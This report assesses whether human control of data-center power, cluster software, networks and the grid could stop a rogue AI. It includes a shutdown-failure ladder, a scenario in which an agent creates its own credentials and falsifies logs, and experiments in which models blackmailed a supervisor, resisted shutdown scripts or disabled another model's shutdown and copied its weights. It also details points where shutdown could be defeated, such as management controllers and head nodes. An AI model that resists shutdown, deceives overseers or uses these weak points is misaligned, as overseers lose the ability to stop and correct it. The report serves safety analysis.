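# Human physical control of compute, power and shutdown as a backstop against AI takeover

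## What keeps an AI data center running and the ways to stop it

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses the computers on which companies train AI models and run them for users. The computers need electricity, cooling, network connections and software that assigns the work. Because people own all of this, a common idea about AI safety is that the owners could switch off the machines if an AI system became dangerous. The switch would be a backstop, a last safeguard for when the others have failed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes President Trump expressing this idea, saying that people will "always have something to stop them". The article objects that a strong AI system runs across many computers at once, so there is no single plug to pull.

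Researchers call the emergency "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The narrower case that matters most for switches is a rogue deployment, which the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small rogue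 deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust, and it expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

How much a shutdown switch can achieve depends on how much control has already been lost. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the latter, he recommends spending beforehand to limit what an AI could attack. The discussion below covers cases in which someone can still reach a switch.

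### The layers and their switches

The chips sit in servers, which sit in racks. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a rack that holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) in 18 trays of four, along with eight shelves of power supplies and a liquid cooling circuit. Eight such racks form a unit of 576 GPUs, and customers join units into larger clusters.

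Each server also contains a small second computer, the baseboard management controller. According to the NSA (2023), the American signals intelligence agency, it runs independently of the server's operating system. It also keeps working when the server is off. An administrator can use it to switch a machine off from another city, even if the machine's own software has frozen or ignores commands. Engineers call this out-of-band management, meaning control through a channel that does not depend on the server's normal network or operating system. DMTF's *DSP0266 1.19.0*, an industry specification, defines Redfish, a common interface for this that works across manufacturers. Lenovo's *POST*, a page from a server manual, lists shutdown options including GracefulShutdown, which gives the operating system time to close its programs, and ForceOff, which does not wait. Anyone who holds the controller's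 credentials and can reach its network can send either command to shut down that one server.

Intruders value this channel for the same reason. The NSA warned that the controller's firmware is highly privileged, and that an attacker who gets into it can run a server remotely while bypassing the usual security tools. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, added that owners often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation for these controllers. NVIDIA's design puts them on a separate network for devices that should be physically isolated from users. An AI system that reached this network would have access to the off switches for the whole cluster, and could presumably lock the administrators out of them.

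A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would build an operating licence into the chip itself. The chip would run only while it held a valid authorization, according to Axios. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

The next layer up is the cluster-management software, which decides which jobs run on which machines and starts, stops and restarts them. One such package is NVIDIA's Mission Control. Its central program runs on two "head nodes", which store the operating system for every other machine, collect measurements from them and coordinate job scheduling through two widely used tools, Slurm and Kubernetes. At this layer, an operator can stop one model without stopping the others. In Slurm, the operator runs the command scancel followed by the job number. Kubernetes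 replaces programs that stop, so the operator has to set the number of copies it maintains to zero.

Customers pay for software that keeps jobs running through hardware failures. NVIDIA offers a feature called Autonomous Job Recovery on several of its systems. It monitors jobs and restarts them after recoverable failures, with support for resuming from a saved checkpoint. This saves money when a chip burns out during a training run, but an operator who cuts power to a few servers without first cancelling the job may find it running again on others.

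Cutting the network leaves the chips running but cuts the model off from its users and from machines elsewhere. The site's network staff can do this, as can the carriers that connect the site to the internet. The cut can be as small as temporarily blocking one address. If it takes down the site's main connections, every customer in the building goes offline, and remote administrators lose access unless the management network has its own outside connection.

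Pumps, valves and circuit breakers answer to a building management system, which the customer supplies. NVIDIA publishes instructions for connecting it to Mission Control so that the two can deal with coolant leaks, and the instructions show in detail who can cut what:

- When a compute tray leaks, the tray's own controller starts a shutdown timer. When a tray of network switches leaks, the cluster software powers it off through Redfish and opens a service ticket for an inspection on site.
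- When the cluster software detects a leak at rack level, it cuts the output of the power shelves at once and notifies the building system, which opens the breakers to the rack and closes the liquid valves in both directions.
- When a whole row leaks, the building system opens the breakers to every rack in the row and shuts down the row's cooling unit.

The switches for a rapid physical stop already exist. They can cut power to anything from four GPUs to a row of racks, and they work without a person. The building system can also open breakers based on its own sensors, without an order from the cluster software, which gives the operator a second way to shut off the same racks. But the two systems exchange messages over an ordinary network connection, which NVIDIA recommends protecting with a firewall and encryption. A program that controlled the head nodes could send messages to the building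 system over that connection.

When the grid supply fails, batteries and on-site generators keep a data center running. The facility operator controls this backup power and can isolate a hall or the whole building. Some sites also have behind-the-meter generation, a power plant of their own that supplies them without passing through the public grid. Batteries are now used during normal operation as well as in outages. Malik reports for Bloomberg, in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, that training makes the power use of hundreds of thousands of GPUs rise and fall together within milliseconds. According to one of her sources, engineers at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis installed batteries to smooth these swings after gas turbines had developed cracks.

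The last layer is the grid connection, which the utility or the grid operator can cut. According to an energy executive quoted by Malik, a one-gigawatt data center draws as much power as a city the size of Boston. Cutting the connection removes the outside supply from everything inside at once, but the data center may keep running until its backup power runs out.

### Owning a machine and being able to halt it

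A data center of this size needs software to run it, because no staff could place jobs on thousands of GPUs by hand. Much of that software is ordinary automation with no AI in it. The scheduler allocates the chips, the recovery service isolates faulty hardware, and a program can even request a technician, as with NVIDIA's service tickets. AI is most visible in security monitoring. At OpenAI, according to Axios, an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of other AI agents and alerts staff when one of them seems to be doing something dangerous. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. Procurement matters too, because companies rent computing capacity through accounts, and an agent with purchasing authority can add machines that no person has on a list.

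Each of these arrangements puts something between the owner and the machine. When an owner wants to power off a rack remotely in NVIDIA's layout, an administrator logs in through a gateway computer that belongs to the company's general IT department, goes from there to a head node, and sends the command over the management network to the controllers in the rack. The gateway has to accept the login, and the head node has to pass on the command and accurately report what happened. The shutdown path is the whole route from the person who gives a stop order to the machine that halts. Holding legal title to the hardware does not by itself give the owner control of that path.

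The head node coordinates scheduling, gathers the measurements that administrators rely on, sends remote power commands and notifies the building system of leaks. An intruder there could interfere with all four functions, so the node could be the source of a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards because they share a component. A technician can avoid this problem by cutting power at the breaker panel, but only if they know which panel to use and can get into the building.

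Shutdown is also harder because the company that owns the hardware often doesn't own the building. NVIDIA's customers own their racks but may keep them in a commercial data center that rents space to many firms, an arrangement known as colocation. A third company may have trained the model, and a fourth may offer it to the public. Each can stop only part of the operation. The building operator can cut the power but may not know which model runs on which rack.

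### The six-rung ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, October 2026) lists the possible responses in the United States in order, from the most precise to the most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
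| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
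| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is enough to fail, and the legal powers fit badly or have never faced a test |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent has computers abroad |

There is already some evidence of trouble on the lowest rungs. Colgan and colleagues point to signs from testing that agents may be able to get around monitoring, and say that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about. According to Axios, in a test described in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 model, automated monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so the figures don't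 show how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehavior.

Grid disconnection becomes relevant only when the earlier measures have failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act, because the AI is operating autonomously. An intruding AI may be using the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people responsible may not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures are not independent, so the six measures are more likely to fail together than their number suggests. A capable AI acting to keep itself running could deceive or coerce the people who would give the order and feed them false readings, causing several failures at once.

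In the researchers' example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account and gives the firm falsified logs. The company that trained the base model has no operational control over the adapted version or the hardware. The first three rungs are already unavailable, even though the scenario doesn't require an AI beyond human understanding. The example assumes that the agent stays put. The researchers concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could hide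 in sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the giant training sites.

Physical measures tend to be more drastic than software ones, as the ladder suggests, but not always. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts interventions by "level", from the hardware up to the software through which an AI acts, and describes both narrow and broad switches at every level. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Software switches have a similar range. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. Suspending a large customer's account takes a few lines of code and may stop a business, which is far more disruptive than powering off one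 tray of four GPUs. Bills in Congress also use the term "kill switch" broadly. Under Representative Ted Lieu's version, DW reports, a company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes, with no physical switch involved.

Feldgoise and colleagues also stress that each level has its own "intervention owner", the party with the technical ability to carry out the order. That party need not be the technology's developer or owner, and an order sent to the wrong party does nothing. Blocking an address or an account may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial chatbot, but an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may call for a combination of broad measures by several owners.

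### One stop order, three sites

Suppose a developer's model runs on the developer's own campus, on machines rented from a cloud provider, and in a colocation building where a business customer runs a licensed copy on its own racks. An AI monitor flags the model's behavior and pages the staff on duty. If the developer follows the rule Axios describes at OpenAI, the staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes.

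Suppose the staff have the power to pause one agent but come to believe that the whole model has to stop, which would cut off every user. They call an executive. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so she has no agreed standard to apply. If she says yes, the staff face the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues list for any such order: where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result.

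Staff on the campus can stop a model quickly. An engineer revokes the model's credentials, turns off automatic recovery and cancels its jobs in the scheduler, while other models on the same cluster keep running. If some jobs survive, the engineer sends the servers a ForceOff command through the management network. If that also fails, a technician opens the breakers to the racks, which stops everything else running on them too.

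A developer that rents machines from a cloud provider has no physical access to them, so it must shut them down through its account, which takes minutes if the account works. If the agent has changed the password, someone has to phone the provider and prove that they represent the developer. The provider must also search for machines that the agent rented under other names, because the developer's inventory won't list them.

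The colocation site is the hardest to shut down. The developer can set contract terms for the customer but doesn't control the racks, so it can only ask the customer to turn them off. The customer sees nothing wrong in its own logs and has clients waiting. The building operator could open the breakers but would probably want a court order before cutting power to a paying tenant's racks. Meanwhile, the copy there keeps running and stays connected to the network. The shutdown order isn't complete until this last site is off, however quickly the campus shut down.

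After a shutdown, staff still have to verify that the model has stopped running, because a model that no longer answers users may still be computing. They check how much power the racks draw, preferably from the building's meters, since the cluster software may also have failed. A halted model still exists as files in storage, and anyone with access to those files and enough chips can start it again.

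### Four views of the backstop

People disagree about how well this chain of switches would work against an AI system that tried to stay on. Some think people would keep final control because AI systems depend on them for electricity, spare parts and repairs. Others expect a capable AI to foresee a shutdown and prevent it before anyone gives the order. Another worry is that the switches would work but nobody would use them in time. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to shut down systems that earn them revenue. Some engineers and policy researchers believe that people can build a dependable shutdown mechanism if the AI has no access to the systems that carry it out.

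## The case that AI remains dependent on people for power, parts and repair

The most reassuring of these views starts from upkeep. Data centers wear out, and AI systems can't yet run a power station, make their own chips or replace a burnt-out part. People do all of that. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: Advanced AI needs large computing sites, which are few, fixed in place and easy to find.
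- Premise 2: These sites need a steady supply of electricity or fuel, spare parts and skilled labor, and within several years they need new chips.
- Premise 3: People provide all of this through an industry that spans many countries and relies on know-how that nobody has fully written down.
- Premise 4: An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to reach them.
- Conclusion: Until such an AI can replace the people who maintain it, it can't afford to kill them, and they can stop it by withholding their work.

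The premises support the claim about killing much better than the claim about withholding work, because an AI could need workers in general even if no particular group of workers could stop it.

In a post about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, the research group AI Impacts argues that such a system would still depend on people. People run the power plants, and GPUs last only about five to seven years. Replacement GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step. AI Impacts concludes that "murdering all humans is suicide" for the AI. To the objection that a clever system could learn the missing skills, the group replies that it would have to practice them first or risk its future on untested abilities. Practice would be hard to hide, because noticing an AI making semiconductors or running its own electric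 grid would be much easier than telling whether it is deceiving people about its goals, which may be difficult.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's study of how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. They found that it would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, so in his view dependence on people is a real obstacle but may not last.

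Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, have debated how long this dependence will last. In an essay from early 2026, Cotra defined a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as AI systems, together with their chips, robots and industry, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to maintain power plants and buildings just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centers. She puts the chance of such a population within ten years at more than half.

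In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He reasons about AI much as he would about any other technology. Six years ago he reported on sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, and they still haven't, although they needed no technical breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars work, but the company will need years to expand. A humanoid robot has to match the human hand, which is full of touch sensors, and work for years without costly repairs. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to a hundred million cheap, durable robots. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so progress in AI could quickly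 make existing robots useful. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee doesn't dispute this.

Regulators could use AI's dependence on electricity to impose safety conditions on data centers. Horn, a specialist in the electric grid, estimates that electricity makes up about a quarter of a data center's cost and notes that government agencies already regulate the grid heavily. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electric utility, already has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining and can turn down a connection request that misstates the use. Similar rules for AI would work best on big sites that need the public grid and worst on sites that generate their own power.

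This dependence also helps before any crisis. An AI that must secure fuel, parts and cooperative staff before it can act openly has to take more steps and involve more people, which gives its overseers more time and more opportunities to notice what it is doing.

### Who buys, installs and replaces the hardware

Whether people can withhold support depends on who makes each decision and how much that person knows. In a typical purchase of AI hardware, the work divides roughly like this:

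| Step | Who acts | What software commonly handles | Where a person can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Engineers and capacity planners | Demand forecasts, layout models | Design review |
| Approve and pay | Executives, finance staff, lenders | Routing of requests, routine small orders | Budget decision, loan, bank transfer |
| Manufacture | Chip designers, chip factories, server makers | Much of the factory equipment | Supplier declines the order, or a government denies an export licence |
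| Ship | Freight companies, customs officers | Booking and tracking | Customs hold, refused cargo |
| Install | Contractors, electricians, inspectors, utility | Server tests, loading of operating systems | Inspector withholds approval, or the utility doesn't connect the site |
| Replace | Technicians, the manufacturer's field staff | Fault detection, isolation of servers, repair tickets, reordering of stock | Technician leaves the ticket open, or supplier sends no parts |

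Human refusal is a stronger check on the growth of AI infrastructure than on its upkeep. A new campus passes through every row of the table, and at each one someone with authority reviews a large expense. A replacement memory module passes through almost none of them, because a program finds the fault and writes the ticket, and a technician with many similar tickets swaps in a part from the shelf.

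Software already does most fault-finding. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a tool at Meta that looks for the server responsible when a training job hangs. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. People still needed several hours to several days to investigate some faults, which involved numerical errors or silently corrupted data. Meta traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers. A site without staff could keep computing wrong answers for a while before anything switched itself off.

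An AI agent that rents cloud capacity bypasses nearly everything in the table, because it doesn't have to specify or ship hardware or employ technicians. The cloud provider's staff repair the machines for the provider's own reasons, usually without knowing whose program runs on them. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent works under its deployer's billing account, so the people who replace its failed parts would be doing their ordinary jobs. They could refuse to help the agent only after someone told them they were helping it.

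### How fast a site decays without repair

Suppose everyone stopped repairing a data center but the power stayed on. A simple model treats each chip as having the same chance of failing in any year, whatever its age. The number still working after t years is then

N(t) = N₀·e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the failure rate. If 9 percent of the chips fail in a year, an illustrative figure, λ is −ln(0.91), or about 0.094. After one year 91 percent still work, after three years 75 percent, and after five years 62 percent. Half are left after ln(2)/0.094, which is a little over seven years. The answer is the same for a thousand chips or a million.

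In Meta's records of a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and attributed 78 percent of them to hardware. That is about 0.65 hardware interruptions per server per year. If each server holds eight GPUs, a common layout, there are about eight hardware interruptions a year for every hundred GPUs, which is close to the illustrative 9 percent, though the comparison is rough.

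Interruption counts can overstate permanent losses, however, because a part that fails once may work again after a reset. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, notes that operators also take servers out of service for poor performance or as a precaution. The counts can also understate losses, because one failed component may disable a server with eight working GPUs. If every hardware interruption at Meta had permanently removed a whole server, half the servers would have been lost in about 13 months. That is a pessimistic lower bound, and the real time is probably much longer.

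Spare GPUs would delay the effect of losing human repair. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error data from Delta, a large research computer, to project that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs to keep running despite failures. If 9 percent of GPUs failed each year, a cluster with 5 percent to spare would stay at full capacity for about six months without repair, and one with 20 percent for almost two years.

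Hardware failures disrupt training sooner than ordinary use. In conventional large-scale training, all the GPUs work in step, so one failure halts the job. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and each restart takes up to ten minutes. They propose restarting only the affected group of GPUs while the others continue, which raises productive time from 44 to 80 percent. A finished model serving users is even less vulnerable, because its copies run separately and a dead server takes down only the copies on it. By the formula, an AI that could run on a tenth of the original chips could keep running for 24 years.

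The 24-year figure is not credible, because equipment ages and chips are only one of the things that break. Among the parts that Meta counted, GPU memory accounted for the most interruptions, at 22.9 percent, followed by devices on PCIe, the connection that links cards inside a server, at 18 percent. Faulty GPU computation accounted for 7.4 percent, network switches and cables for 5.3 percent, and system cooling for 0.3 percent, or two cases.

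Cui found nearly the reverse for memory, which went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. The weakest component was the GPU System Processor, a small controller on the GPU. However, Cui measured errors while the other study measured interrupted training, and Delta includes older chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that NVIDIA's H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100. It also cites production figures from Alibaba showing that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their rack switches fail each month, as do 0.051 percent of the switches. Both rates are less than 1 percent a year. GPU memory is therefore the best candidate for the part that fails most often in recent hardware.

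The parts that fail most often may not be the ones that stop a site. A dead memory module disables one GPU or one server, while a failed pump, breaker or transformer can stop a row or a building. Operators install backups for such equipment, so its early failures barely show up in counts of interrupted training jobs. Without repairs, the backups would run out. A rack that NVIDIA's software had shut off because of a leak would also stay off until a technician came. An abandoned site would probably lose whole racks and rows well before individual failures had disabled half its chips.

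### A slow lever and an emergency stop

At a 9 percent yearly failure rate, refusing all repairs for a month would remove less than 1 percent of the chips from service. Even at the pessimistic rate drawn from Meta's interruptions, it would remove about 5 percent of the servers. A refusal to supply parts would therefore barely slow the agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, which does its damage within weeks. Stopping a system in minutes or hours requires the software and power switches, and even a strong case that AI depends on people is little evidence of whether those switches would work.

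Over a period of years, supply is a serious constraint, especially on growth. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs and haven't written them down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could relearn it by trial and error.

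Her reply describes how the industry might develop, but Lee's describes it today, when a handful of chip suppliers could deny an AI new hardware. Doing so would constrain the AI slowly. A chip operating licence would speed this up because it would also cover chips already installed.

### Why dependence may not give people control

The strongest objection is that an AI can depend on people without obeying them. Cotra grants that AI systems might take and keep control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. The Existential Risk Observatory, answering Vermeer, argues that an AI in control could make part of the population do whatever work it needed, and would have no reason to hurry. The argument that killing off humanity would be suicide for the AI still holds, because the AI would need to keep people alive. But people kept alive to do maintenance, such as changing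 memory modules, would be far from having final control over the AI.

On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization on Earth using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers couldn't physically do anything on Earth themselves.

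An AI could get the labor it needs by coercing people, deceiving them, or paying them. AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills, and answers that these people are many and spread across the world, which makes them harder to win over than a small, chosen group. Lee also relies on this dispersion, arguing that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. But the miner doesn't need to be persuaded. He sells copper to a buyer who sells it to another buyer, and nobody asks him to approve its final use. The case for dependence seems weakest here, because only people who knew what they were serving would need to be won over, and they might be few.

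A more direct route is for an AI to give people work orders. Cotra and Lee discuss a system in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He doubts that a few thousand people could sustain such a system, because so many jobs need a person in a particular place. Cotra wants researchers to track how the number of people an AI needs changes over time. She argues that coercing a million people is a different problem from coercing a few hundred, and that once an AI needs only a few hundred, a small group of defectors might be enough.

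An AI could also partly work around the shortage, for example by stockpiling parts or running on fewer chips. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it overlooks obvious workarounds and so overstates the AI's difficulties. Full independence is much harder. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that robots would have to build more robots until the result was comparable in size to the whole world economy, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It suggests that this might take around a year but concedes that hiding it could be difficult. The one-year figure is speculative and hard to reconcile with Lee's evidence on how slowly robots spread.

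### Robots in data centers today

Robots now being tested could reduce AI's dependence on people. In August 2026 WIRED reported, from interviews with current and former employees, that Meta was testing robots for maintenance. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026), which retells WIRED's report, describes one trial that uses a Kinova robotic arm to turn servers off and on or cut their power, and another robot that swaps network cables. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists another task, reseating hardware, which means pulling out a component and pushing it back in. One technician guessed that, if the trial succeeded, the robots could take over up to 80 percent of some people's workload, but the remaining 20 percent may include the hardest repairs.

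For now, data center robots need human help. According to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, two-armed robots at Meta's Iowa campus have handled cables for about a year under human supervision, and workers complain that autonomous robots spend too long charging. Meta also uses a wheeled robot to keep inventory and is testing whether it can spot failures, but tbreak reports that its camera can't tell a red indicator light from a green one.

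Other companies are at a similar stage. In a Microsoft research system, one robot arm moves cables out of the way and another plugs in a transceiver, the part that joins a cable to a machine. The system has done this on real equipment. Robots in regular service mostly monitor equipment and premises. *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs) describes four-legged robots that patrol a site in Utah, look for overheating equipment and alert the staff.

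None of this comes near Cotra's self-sufficient population, but it does affect the number of people inside the building, which is already small. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that puts the usual workforce of an AI data center at 15 to 300. Meta expects 1,000 permanent jobs at Hyperion, its US$50 billion site in Louisiana. These workers could notice that something was wrong and walk to a breaker. Sheera (2026), in *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, quotes a complaint about Meta's hiring that "They no longer want people who can think independently." If that is accurate, the company is losing judgment on site as well as headcount, and a technician who follows instructions without question is a poor safeguard against a false work order.

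The simplest of Meta's robots, a mechanical finger that presses the power button on a small computer at a remote operator's request, may matter most for shutdown. It is already in service at some sites. A machine with no remote power control stays off once a technician has switched it off by hand, but after a finger is installed, anyone who can send it commands can switch the machine back on.

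## The case that a capable AI would defeat a shutdown before it was ordered

Withholding repairs or opening a breaker can stop an AI only if people realize that something is wrong and the equipment responds to them. An AI that understood this could work against both conditions long before anyone ordered a shutdown. Many AI safety researchers expect a sufficiently capable system to do so, and their argument has three steps. An AI with almost any goal will do better at it if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. An AI that understands its own position will see that open resistance would prompt people to switch it off, so it will behave well for as long as the switch works. People will therefore make their first real attempt to shut it down at a time the AI has chosen, when the switch has probably already stopped working.

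### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

Computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first step with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch a cup of coffee. The robot disables its own off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*). Survival helps with fetching coffee, as it does with most tasks, so the robot protects itself even though nobody programmed it to value survival. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on the duty of states to regulate AI, recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stronger claim that a superintelligent AI would expect people to try to disable it and would act first to prevent them.

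None of this requires the AI to be hostile or conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They add that continued operation may be useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must resist intervention.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that an AI may have many goals, and that survival can help with one while conflicting with another, such as respect for human preferences. Anyone who predicts that the AI will resist shutdown therefore has to assume something about which goals it has and how it weighs them. Those who argue that AI could cause human extinction have to assume even more, because an extinction-level catastrophe would frustrate a great many goals. They must assume that the AI places no value on human welfare, or that its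 other goals outweigh it. Thorstad considers these premises strong and thinks nobody has yet adequately defended them. His objection has less force against the narrower worry that an AI would defeat a shutdown backstop, since it could resist shutdown without expecting any catastrophe to follow.

Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, has stated the first step as a theorem, which Thorstad sets out. An agent knows that someone will press its shutdown button with probability g if it does nothing. It can interfere to lower the probability to f, or press the button itself to raise it to h, where f < g < h. Thornley's six assumptions include that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans by reasoning backward from its later choices, and that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterward. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably interfere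 if it prefers what it expects to happen without the shutdown, and reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects after the shutdown. It might leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

The assumption about tampering is the easiest to dispute. Thorstad describes his dog, who picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but the request changes what he prefers to do. Similarly, an AI could prefer to keep running until someone tells it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Only experiments can settle whether training reliably produces such an AI.

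### Experiments on shutdown resistance

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, it described a test in which the model read fictional emails. As Thorstad recounts, the model could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The most comprehensive study that Thorstad discusses comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control AI models. They gave 13 models a list of math problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to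 95 percent of cases. CleanTechnica's *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (2025) quotes a September 2025 summary in which Palisade reported a maximum of 97 percent and said that some models interfered even when explicitly instructed not to.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67 percent when the prompt explained that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and 2 percent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

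According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to request problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said the reason for the shutdown was to delete the model and replace it with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder after hearing that. The result suggests that conflicting instructions had confused the models, at least in this task.

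Confusion is only a partly reassuring explanation, because the operator's shutdown script still failed. The models had orders to finish a list of problems, and a shutdown would have stopped them, which is roughly the position of Russell's coffee robot. But better wording reduced the failures, which makes them look more like an engineering fault than a fixed drive. Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one task, that nothing harmful depended on it, and that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the persistent resistance. He reads much of the data on the other 12 as evidence against widespread resistance.

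The results of a 2026 experiment are harder to explain as a reaction to an interrupted task. In a working paper covered by Fortune (2026), researchers from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether seven models would protect another AI model from shutdown. All seven did so to a significant extent. Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown mechanism in up to 95 percent of trials and copied out the other model's weights, the files that make up a trained model, in up to 97 percent. Some of this happened even when the other model was an adversary. The highest figures come from the conditions that produced the most interference, so they aren't typical. Still, the result matters for companies that use one AI to monitor another, because a monitor that protects the system it is supposed to report would be a poor safeguard.

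### Waiting for the switch to fail

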